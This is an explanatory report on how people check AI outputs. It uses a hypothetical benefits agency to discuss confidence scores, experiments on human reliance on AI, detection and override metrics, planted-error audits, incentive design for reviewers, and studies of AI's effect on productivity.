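A system gives the clearest warning when it declines to answer because it lacks the information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how well language models do this, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

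Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, one of the lowest of any model. Knowing more does not seem to prevent guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 57%, because those wrong answers made up 12 of the 21 percentage points it failed to answer correctly.

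A rate of 57% is a share of only the questions the model did not get right, so it does not mean that 57% of all its answers are wrong. The test also asks for facts from memory, while the benefits system can use the claim file. The figures still give the agency a reason to test whether its own system leaves the income blank or fills in a plausible number when a payslip is missing.

### Routing and display

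Software can use a confidence score to decide which outputs a person checks (*routing*), or show the score to the worker, who has to decide what it means (*display*). The same score can be used for both, but display takes some of the worker's time and attention.

Suppose the 40 lowest-scored drafts contain six of the day's ten errors. If software puts those drafts at the top of the queue, the reviewer can spend all 150 minutes fully checking them and will find about 5.6 errors (37.5 × 6 / 40), three times the 1.9 expected from picking drafts at random.

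Now suppose the screen shows a score on every draft and the reviewer spends ten seconds weighing each score. That takes 33 minutes in total, which leaves time for only 29 full checks. A reviewer who checks the 29 lowest-scored drafts will find about 4.4 errors.

| | Full checks | Errors found if the 40 lowest-scored drafts hold 6 | Errors found if they hold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score, drafts picked at random | 37 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
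| Software sorts the drafts by score | 37 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Reviewer weighs each score for 10 seconds | 29 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

In the last column the score is uninformative, because 40 drafts picked at random would also contain two errors on average. Sorting by such a score does no harm, but displaying it takes up the time of eight full checks without helping the reviewer find errors. If weighing the score takes ten seconds per draft, the display helps only when the 40 lowest-scored drafts contain at least three of the ten errors. If it takes 30 seconds, the benefit disappears even when they contain six.

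Routing might also help workers catch a larger share of the errors in the drafts they check, because people tend to miss a smaller share when errors are more common. Six errors in 40 drafts is a rate of 15%, three times the rate in the whole pile. The calculation doesn't include this possible benefit because it assumes that a full check always finds the error.

The drawback is that nobody reads the other 160 drafts, which contain four errors. The agency has in effect automated those decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how well a person would have done with them.

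### An experiment with 3,500 fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues (latest version January 2026) tested both uses of scores in the same setting. They recruited US adults online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that grew with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and its scores were recalibrated as described above. About 65% of the statements in the database were true.

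In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that each was true. They got 73.5% right. They would have got 73.3% right by copying the AI, so at first sight they added almost nothing.

The results behind this average differed greatly depending on the AI's confidence. When the AI put the probability at 50%, copying it would have been no better than chance, but people got 62% right. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by copying it, because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. The SNAP caseworkers on the underreliance plateau had a similar problem.

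People also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. But they still followed the AI less often than they should have when it was confident.

This seems to have happened because participants overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting any undue distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. In an earlier study, which Agarwal also worked on, professional radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals and amateurs may differ in this way, so telling people to trust the AI more could be the right advice for professionals but fail to address amateurs'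 overconfidence.

These results lead to a rule for deciding which cases to automate. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. An AI that decides alone chooses the more likely answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide only if V(x) is higher than that probability.

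| Probability that the statement is true (x) | AI alone is right | People are right, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | The AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | The AI |

In the first-stage data, people did better than the AI when x was between 33% and 69%. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five arrangements based on these results. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated statements as zero.

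| Arrangement | Right | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without scores | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the score | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without scores | 74.7% | 16 |

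When people made every decision, showing the score raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Replacing the exact score with one of three levels made no significant difference, so a simple signal was enough. The levels were shown as numbers rather than colours: 24%, 57% and 81%, the average scores within each range.

Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about added another 2.6 points and cut working time by more than half. Showing people the score on the remaining statements brought no significant gain, which makes sense because a score near 50% contains little information. Nearly all the value of the scores came from using them to decide whether the AI or a person should handle each statement.

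These participants were 3.7 seconds faster per statement when they saw the score, mostly because they spent less time on statements where the AI was confident. The benefits reviewer's ten seconds are an assumption, and a real reviewer might also become faster by treating a high score as a reason not to open the file. Spending less time did little harm in the experiment, where the quality of people's own information fell noticeably only for statements that the AI confidently rated as false. It could do more harm in an office where a wrong letter costs a family its rent.

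The automation result depends on the AI being about as good as the people. Participants who saw a score of 81% were right 79% of the time, so replacing them with the AI improved the results. At the agency, a reviewer who spends four minutes with the payslips will find nearly every error, and would do better than the AI even on the high-scored drafts, where it is right 97.5% of the time. If the agency sends those drafts out unread, it does so because it lacks the time to check them, and it accepts that about four wrong letters will go out each day.

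### Replacing the number with a yes or no

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) found that a less precise signal can be better than an exact one. Its method divides scores into a few groups, at thresholds chosen to improve decisions, and shows the worker only the group.

The experiment involved 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each reviewed 50 real applications from a lender's records, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a bonus for approving borrowers who had repaid on time and refusing those who had not. The AI's score was its estimate of the probability of repayment.

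| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50% brought a significant improvement over no AI, but the exact score did not. Specialists also decided about three seconds (7%) faster with the signal than with the exact score, although the experiment was too small to measure time precisely. Yes-or-no signals at the other two thresholds brought no improvement, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the result.

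Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to specialists giving the AI too little weight. Someone who sees a score of 51% may refuse the loan because of a doubt about the applicant's income. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50%, the same person has to allow that it could be 90%, and is more likely to approve. The less informative display therefore leads more people to the decision the AI favours.

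This was an advantage because the AI was much better than the specialists. Always following it would have led to the right decision 82% of the time, and it had every fact the specialists had. The same method would be risky where workers have information the system lacks, since it would also make them less likely to act on that information. The participants in the fact-checking experiment could search the internet, which may be one reason a simpler signal did only as well as the exact score there.

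The threshold also has to suit the decision. Loan specialists lose the same bonus for refusing a good borrower as for approving a bad one, so 50% is the natural threshold for them. In the benefits office, a 50% threshold would probably be useless, because even the 40 lowest-scored drafts are right 85% of the time and almost every draft would get a "yes". A label that marked the 40 drafts most in need of a check would help the reviewer more.

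Workers' preferences are a weak guide to choosing a display. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered the specialists a choice, 69 wanted the exact score, 45 wanted a yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal chose the exact score.

### Why experiments on displayed scores disagree

In both of those experiments, comparing advice that included an exact score with no advice mixes the effect of the score with the effect of the advice. Other researchers gave everyone AI advice and varied only whether it came with a score.

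In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online participants to use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants also saw a confidence score, which showed how many times out of ten the AI's prediction was correct for similar people. These participants trusted the AI more when the score was high and less when it was low, which is what a confidence score should achieve, but their predictions did not become more accurate.

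*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports an experiment in which 135 people identified objects in distorted photographs, first alone and then with one of three AI systems. Showing the AI's confidence raised the odds of a right answer by 14% with the most accurate system and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. For people who would otherwise get 70% right, that would mean a rise to 73% or a fall to 64%. Showing confidence had no clear effect with the middle system.

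In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to name the plant or animal in 32 pictures. Everyone saw the AI's suggestions in order of likelihood, and about half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each suggestion. This extra information raised accuracy from 52% to 57%. It did not slow participants down, as both groups took about ten seconds per picture to reach their final answer.

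| Task | More accurate alone | Effect of showing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting incomes | About equal | No gain in accuracy |
| Distorted photographs, weakest AI | People | Fewer right answers |
| Distorted photographs, middle AI | About equal | No clear effect |
| Distorted photographs, strongest AI | The AI | More right answers |
| Plants and animals | The AI (59% against 36%) | More right answers |

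Scores helped when the AI was more accurate than the people, but they may have done so only by persuading people to follow it. That could explain the results for plants and animals, where participants who saw percentages came close to the 59% they would have scored by always taking the first suggestion. It does not explain the results for photographs. With the strongest AI, people who saw its confidence switched to its answer less readily than people who didn't, and were right more often. The scores apparently helped them recognise when to keep their own answer.

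Calibration may explain more. The least accurate AI in the photograph experiment was also the worst calibrated, and people who saw its confidence changed their answers more often, to their disadvantage. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the misleading scores were responsible, but the experiment could not separate poor calibration from poor accuracy. People who saw confidence were shown all the likely categories shaded in green, while the others saw only the top one, so an unreliable AI may also have confused the first group by suggesting several wrong answers at once.

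Zhang and colleagues had checked that the scores in the income experiment matched actual accuracy, but good calibration wasn't enough. They suggest that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's mistakes. When the AI was unsure about someone's income, participants had to rely on much the same facts as the AI, and these were often just as ambiguous to them. Some participants also knew the person's marital status, which the AI did not, but this made incomes only slightly more predictable. With 72 people divided among eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

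In most of these experiments people had nothing further to check, so a score could only change how much they believed the AI. The benefits reviewer is better placed, because a low score is a reason to open the payslips, which can settle the question. This is another argument for using scores to choose what to check.

### How people read the numbers

Even an accurate score may not affect decisions as its designers expect. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people said how likely they would be to approve loans. Some saw the AI model's original scores, while others saw scores the researchers had calibrated. Calibration reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from about nine percentage points to one for rain, and from six to one for loans. But it made no noticeable difference to people's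 trust or to how closely their decisions followed the scores.

One possible reason is that each person saw only 20 cases, too few to notice a gap of nine points. Nizri and colleagues propose another, based on prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. A stated probability p affects their decisions as if it were

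w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ measures the strength of the distortion. With the paper's value for US respondents, γ = 0.71, a stated 95% counts as about 86%. The benefits reviewer would then treat a draft marked 95% as if it had a 14% chance of being wrong instead of 5%.

Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel out this distortion by showing numbers more extreme than the calibrated ones. People's decisions then followed the scores more closely, but that doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were better. The displayed numbers are also inaccurate, so a reviewer who kept a tally would find that drafts marked 95% were right less than 95% of the time and might stop believing the scores. Making high scores more persuasive could also be harmful when the reviewer's job is to find errors.

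Scores from different systems are hard to compare. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. Each team answered a question, then saw answers, scores and explanations from two AI systems before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

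When teams revised their answers, they relied on agreement between AI systems in 55% of cases and on their own knowledge in 35%. They relied on confidence scores in only 2%, and doing so led them to the right answer 52% of the time. That last figure is rough because such cases were so rare. The question writers had also looked for topics on which AI systems do badly. Still, the teams had good reason to ignore the scores, because different people had built the systems and the scores were not on a common scale. An office that buys AI tools from two suppliers could have the same problem.

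Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In an experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 more alone. The AI's confidence averaged 80%, which matched its accuracy. Participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, but their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and some of the change remained when they worked alone again. The effect was weaker when people learned after each prediction whether they had been right. No group worked without AI throughout, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

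If this also happens at work, a reviewer who sees "95%" all day may become more confident in their quick approvals without getting better at finding errors. Feedback could counteract this, but reviewers seldom get any. For example, a claimant who receives a wrong letter may take weeks to complain, or may never complain.

### Scores in real jobs

None of these experiments followed people in their ordinary jobs. *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-based Decision Support Systems* (2025) argues that many such studies use artificial situations, often with only two possible answers, and that their results may not carry over to work. Employees have to answer for their decisions, tend to be experts, and often have no choice about using a system. The paper proposes a study of how confidence scores affect decision quality, reliance and perceived task load in a work decision with more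 than two options, but it reports no results.

The existing experiments provide the least evidence about task load. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long people took, as did Dreyfuss and Hoong, but a person can decide faster and still find the work more tiring. A score might reduce the strain of checking by giving the reviewer a place to start, but it might also add strain because the reviewer would have to judge the score as well as the letter.

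Accountability could also change the effect. In these experiments, people who were wrong lost at most a bonus or a chance at a prize. At work, the software may record that a reviewer approved a draft marked 70%, and a supervisor could later ask why. Reviewers might then check low-scored drafts more carefully, which would be useful, but they might also approve high-scored drafts without looking because they could blame the score. If the agency's scores are poor, most of the wrong letters would be among the high-scored drafts.

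## Metrics: how to tell whether checking works

The benefits agency cannot tell whether confidence scores help its reviewer unless it knows how many errors the reviewer catches. Most offices record something easier to count, such as how many items each person finishes.

The number of drafts handled per hour measures the worker's output. To judge the check, the agency needs the *detection rate*, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. To judge the whole process, it needs the number of correct letters per hour of everyone's time, including the time staff spend correcting mistakes.

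These measures can rank the same ways of working very differently. Suppose correcting an error takes ten minutes before the letter goes out, but 90 minutes of various people's time afterwards, including phone calls, an appeal and a new decision. The middle row of the table uses the earlier example in which the 40 lowest-scored drafts contain six of the day's ten errors.

| What the reviewer does | Drafts per hour of reviewing | Detection rate | Total staff time | Correct letters per hour of staff time |
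|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 200 drafts unread | 1,200 | 0% | 910 minutes | 13 |
| Fully checks the 37 lowest-scored drafts | 80 | 56% | 600 minutes | 20 |
| Fully checks all 200 drafts | 15 | 100% | 900 minutes | 13 |

A manager who counts drafts per hour would reward the reviewer who reads nothing. Checking some of the drafts does best in the last column, but that column is calculated on the assumption that every claimant who gets a wrong letter complains. If none complained, there would be no rework, and the reviewer who reads nothing would appear to produce 190 correct letters in ten minutes. The agency therefore has to look for wrong letters itself.

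### Why the override rate misleads

The *override rate* is the share of all AI outputs that the worker rejects or changes. It is popular because the software already records every change. A reviewer who changes 4 of 200 drafts has an override rate of 2%, but very different days can produce the same rate.

| | Errors caught | Good drafts spoiled | Detection rate | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
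| All four changes were right | 4 | 0 | 40% | 6 |
| One change was right | 1 | 3 | 10% | 12 |

Without any reviewer, ten wrong letters would have gone out, so the reviewer in the second row made things worse. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

override rate = eD + (1 − e)F

The agency knows the left side and perhaps e, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

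Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the supplier may have halved the system's errors while the reviewer kept catching 40% of them, or the system may be the same and the reviewer may have stopped opening half the files. A target for overrides would be worse, since a reviewer can meet it by changing drafts that were fine.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

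A reviewer can catch more errors just by objecting more often, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers also use, separates a reviewer's skill at spotting errors from their readiness to object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

Imagine that every draft arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong drafts arouse more on average, but a correct draft about an unusual household may look odd, and a wrong one may look perfectly ordinary. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell the two apart. The *threshold* is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before objecting. (Langer, Baum and Schlicker call the tendency to object "response bias".)

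The standard formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are

d′ = Z(D) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(D) + Z(F)]

where d′ is sensitivity and c the threshold. Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A high c means that the person is slow to object.

| | Errors caught, of 10 | Good drafts questioned, of 190 | d′ | c |
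|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer as usual | 6 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Same reviewer, told to object more readily | 8 | 14 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Same reviewer, with the payslips beside the draft | 8 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Both changes raise the detection rate to 80%, but only the payslips make the reviewer better at telling wrong drafts from right ones. The instruction to object more readily produces ten more needless objections a day. It could still be worthwhile. If each needless objection takes ten minutes to settle, they take 100 minutes in total, while catching two more errors before the letters go out saves 160 minutes.

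The distinction also helps the agency choose a remedy, because urging people to be stricter does not fix a badly designed screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists bad screen design among the things that can stop a person noticing the relevant clues, along with too little time, attention, motivation or training.

Benk and Miller tested whether a system's design can shift the threshold without affecting accuracy. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But all the groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than the group without AI did. People who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly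 from the group without AI in how much evidence they needed. Exploring took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 with a plain recommendation.

The threshold in this experiment was for accepting a theme, not for objecting to a draft. The participants were also lay people solving puzzles, so the finding that task knowledge did not protect them against the shift may not hold for professionals. The experiment does show that two groups with the same accuracy can make different mixes of mistakes. In a benefits office, one mix could mean more wrongful refusals and another more overpayments.

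Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too. Someone must therefore choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and misses, and people may reasonably disagree about which one to use.

### Planted errors

To measure a detection rate, the agency has to know which drafts are wrong. It could have a colleague recheck the drafts the reviewer approved. If the reviewer caught four of the ten errors, the 196 approved drafts contain the other six. A colleague who fully rechecked 100 of those drafts would spend 400 minutes and find about three errors. A *planted error*, a known mistake put into the review queue, gives the same kind of information much faster.

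Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a new US system that randomly showed baggage screeners fictional images of items such as guns. The technique, *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, gives the typical rate as 1–4% of bags. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, in case there is a real threat. The planted images also make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

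Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real threats.

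Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine images from an airport. About one in six images contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that without badly aligned items, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, a small difference.

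Suppose the benefits agency plants two errors a day for five weeks, and the reviewer catches 30 of the 50. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If real errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, between three and five of the ten real errors get through each day. A colleague who caught 36 of 50 would have a rate of 72%, but the six-error difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted errors, the interval around 60% would be narrower, at about 53% to 67%.

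The agency would have to decide where in the process to insert the errors. If it put them straight into the drafts that the reviewer opens, it would learn how well full checks work but nothing about errors in the drafts that the software leaves unread. It should also include some drafts it knows are correct, to measure false alarms. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the airport's system recorded only total rejections, many of them for ordinary breaches such as oversized liquids.

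The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An obvious source is the system's past mistakes that someone corrected. These look natural, but somebody noticed every one of them. An outdated income limit that every reviewer overlooked would never enter the collection, so the estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch would be too high.

### The MIT proposal and objections to it

Armstrong and Shah propose planting errors to counter moral hazard, which they describe as the risk that workers will use AI as a shortcut to produce work that looks impressive but contains errors. Employers would use the results to audit performance and reward vigilance. The proposal is one recommendation in a summary of lessons, and they report no trial of it in an office.

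Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways regulators could check whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that staff have been trained and that there is a stop button. An experiment can show whether staff catch wrong outputs, but it requires expertise and money that a small company may lack, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear.

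One objection to planted errors is that they are a form of surveillance, since the employer records how each person responds to them. Secrecy would make this worse. The airport's screeners knew the system monitored them, and an office could likewise announce the programme and explain who sees the results.

Tests can also damage trust and attention. A reviewer who finds a strange draft may wonder whether it is real or planted by the employer. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the system has indicated that it contains no fictional item. This is one reason they recommend continuing covert tests.

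The most serious objection is that reviewers can be blamed for low scores they could not control. If a reviewer has time to check only 37 of 200 randomly chosen drafts, full checks can achieve a detection rate of at most about 19%. Disciplining the reviewer for that rate would punish them for the length of the queue. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that a human should not be added to a decision process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. An employer could use planted errors to deflect accountability if it used them only to grade individuals.

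Planted errors can also provide evidence that the problem lies in the workload or the screen. The agency has such evidence if every reviewer in the office catches about 20% of the errors, and stronger evidence if the rate rises to 60% when reviewers get half as many drafts.

Ranking individuals requires much more data than judging the office as a whole. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. Buser and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.7 for a rough first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. At the airport, reaching 0.7 required an average of 125 planted images per screener, reaching 0.8 required 214, and reaching 0.9 required 481. At two planted errors a day, the benefits agency would need about five months to reach 214. The numbers would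 differ in an office, because they depend on how much the workers differ from one another, but a manager who disciplines someone after 20 planted errors is probably responding mostly to chance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold.

### Why paying for accuracy gets more expensive

If the agency wants vigilance, it could pay for correct results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in 2025 that this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they called the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that someone who checks a very reliable system spends effort on outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

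Suppose a full check always finds any error, and a reviewer will do one only if it earns them at least $2 more on average. The agency pays a bonus for every letter that turns out to be correct. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus on 95% of letters. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only five percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $2 / 0.05 = $40 per letter to make the reviewer check.

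| Share of drafts that are wrong | Bonus needed per correct letter | Bonuses for 200 correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $40,000 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $400,000 |

No agency would pay these sums. Wharton's account lists what a rational employer might do instead: delay the better system, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. It also suggests a less gloomy option, an AI system that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which work to check.

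Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. With a fixed reward per correct output, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They prove that the payment also grows without limit as p approaches zero under any rule that depends only on accuracy and pays more for better results. Such rules include bonuses for a high overall score, random spot checks and comparisons with other workers' answers.

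For a worker who values every dollar equally, the general proof shows only that the payment must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, that minimum grows by a factor of 2.3, while the bonus in the table grows by a factor of 50. The proof therefore doesn't exclude such a cheap rule at the error rates that offices face, though it doesn't show that an employer could find one.

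The model also excludes negative pay, such as fining the reviewer $40 for each wrong letter. A reviewer who checked everything perfectly would never pay the fine, but real reviewers miss errors, and the fine would have to rise to $2,000 as the AI improved. Few people would accept such a job, especially without the time or authority to stop an error.

### Bonuses for catching planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for correcting planted errors rather than for final accuracy. The employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong on a small, random share of tasks, and pays a bonus for each of those tasks the worker gets right. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes.

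In their model, a worker puts in effort up to the point where

ρ · μ(b) · q′(e) = c′(e)

Here ρ is the share of tasks with planted errors, b is the bonus, μ(b) is its value to the worker, and e is the effort. The term q′(e) is the extra chance of finding an error from a little more effort, and c′(e) is the extra burden of that effort. The AI's own error rate does not appear in the equation.

If the benefits agency plants two errors among every 200 drafts, each draft has a 1% chance of containing one. A reviewer who wants $2 per check would need a $200 bonus for each planted error caught. Catching both earns $400 a day, or $2 for each of the 200 checks, whether the system gets 5% or 0.1% of its drafts wrong. Planting errors therefore keeps the bonus from becoming huge when the system's own errors are rare, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking or give reviewers more time to do it.

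In the model, workers never change a correct output, so there are no false alarms. In an office, a large bonus for catching errors would encourage reviewers to question everything. They would flag more drafts without getting better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. The agency could counter this by planting correct drafts as well and deducting something for each one the reviewer rejects.

The remedy also works only if workers cannot recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues argue that this should generally hold, especially when the planted errors are genuine past mistakes. They tested the method on existing survey and protein data, using a formula in place of workers' actual effort. The method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70–80%, but the test does not show how people would react to the bonuses. Yin and colleagues also ask employers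 to ensure fair wages, transparent policies and respect for workers' autonomy.

### Productivity figures that leave out checking

A company that measures only how quickly people produce work can overlook the verification burden. The clearest evidence comes from a trial by the research organisation METR, in which AI slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

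| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The programmers themselves recorded how long each task took, so they probably misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI.

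Screen recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often reviewed, tested or modified code before discarding it. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code. Checking cannot explain the whole slowdown, because they also spent time writing prompts and waiting, and less time coding and searching.

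The trial also shows how a measure of output can mislead. With AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take. An employer who counted lines would have seen a large improvement even though the work took longer.

Becker, Rush and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large, old and held to high standards, and the programmers knew them so well that AI had less to add. The 95% interval for the increase in time ran from 2% to 39%.

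In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new programmers were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Participants who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while they waited. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but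 that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

A survey avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but again relies on what they believe about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) published the answers of 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as an interactive dashboard that adds little to a research project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

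### Surveys of checking time

Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* brings together the results of 2026 surveys by several software companies on checking AI outputs.

| Sponsor | What the respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Sage, accounting software | 48% of finance professionals spend at least 15 hours a week on verification |
| Foxit, document software | Executives save 4.6 hours a week and spend 4 hours 20 minutes checking; other users save 3.6 hours and spend 3 hours 50 minutes |
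| Workday, personnel and finance software | Correcting and rewriting poor AI output uses up 37% of the time saved |
| Insightsoftware, finance software | Checking creates extra work frequently for 20%, and sometimes for 63% |

According to Foxit's figures, executives gain 16 minutes a week and other users lose 14. Each figure is a small difference between two rough estimates, time saved and time spent checking, so a real loss could easily appear as a gain, or the reverse. Programmers in METR's study got a similar estimate of time saved wrong by about 40 percentage points. People may remember time spent checking more accurately because they actually did it, whereas to estimate time saved they have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

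Sage's figure is also hard to interpret because finance staff checked numbers long before they used AI, so the 15 hours may include work they would have done anyway. Nearly a fifth of the respondents reported more than 30 hours a week, which would leave little time for anything else.

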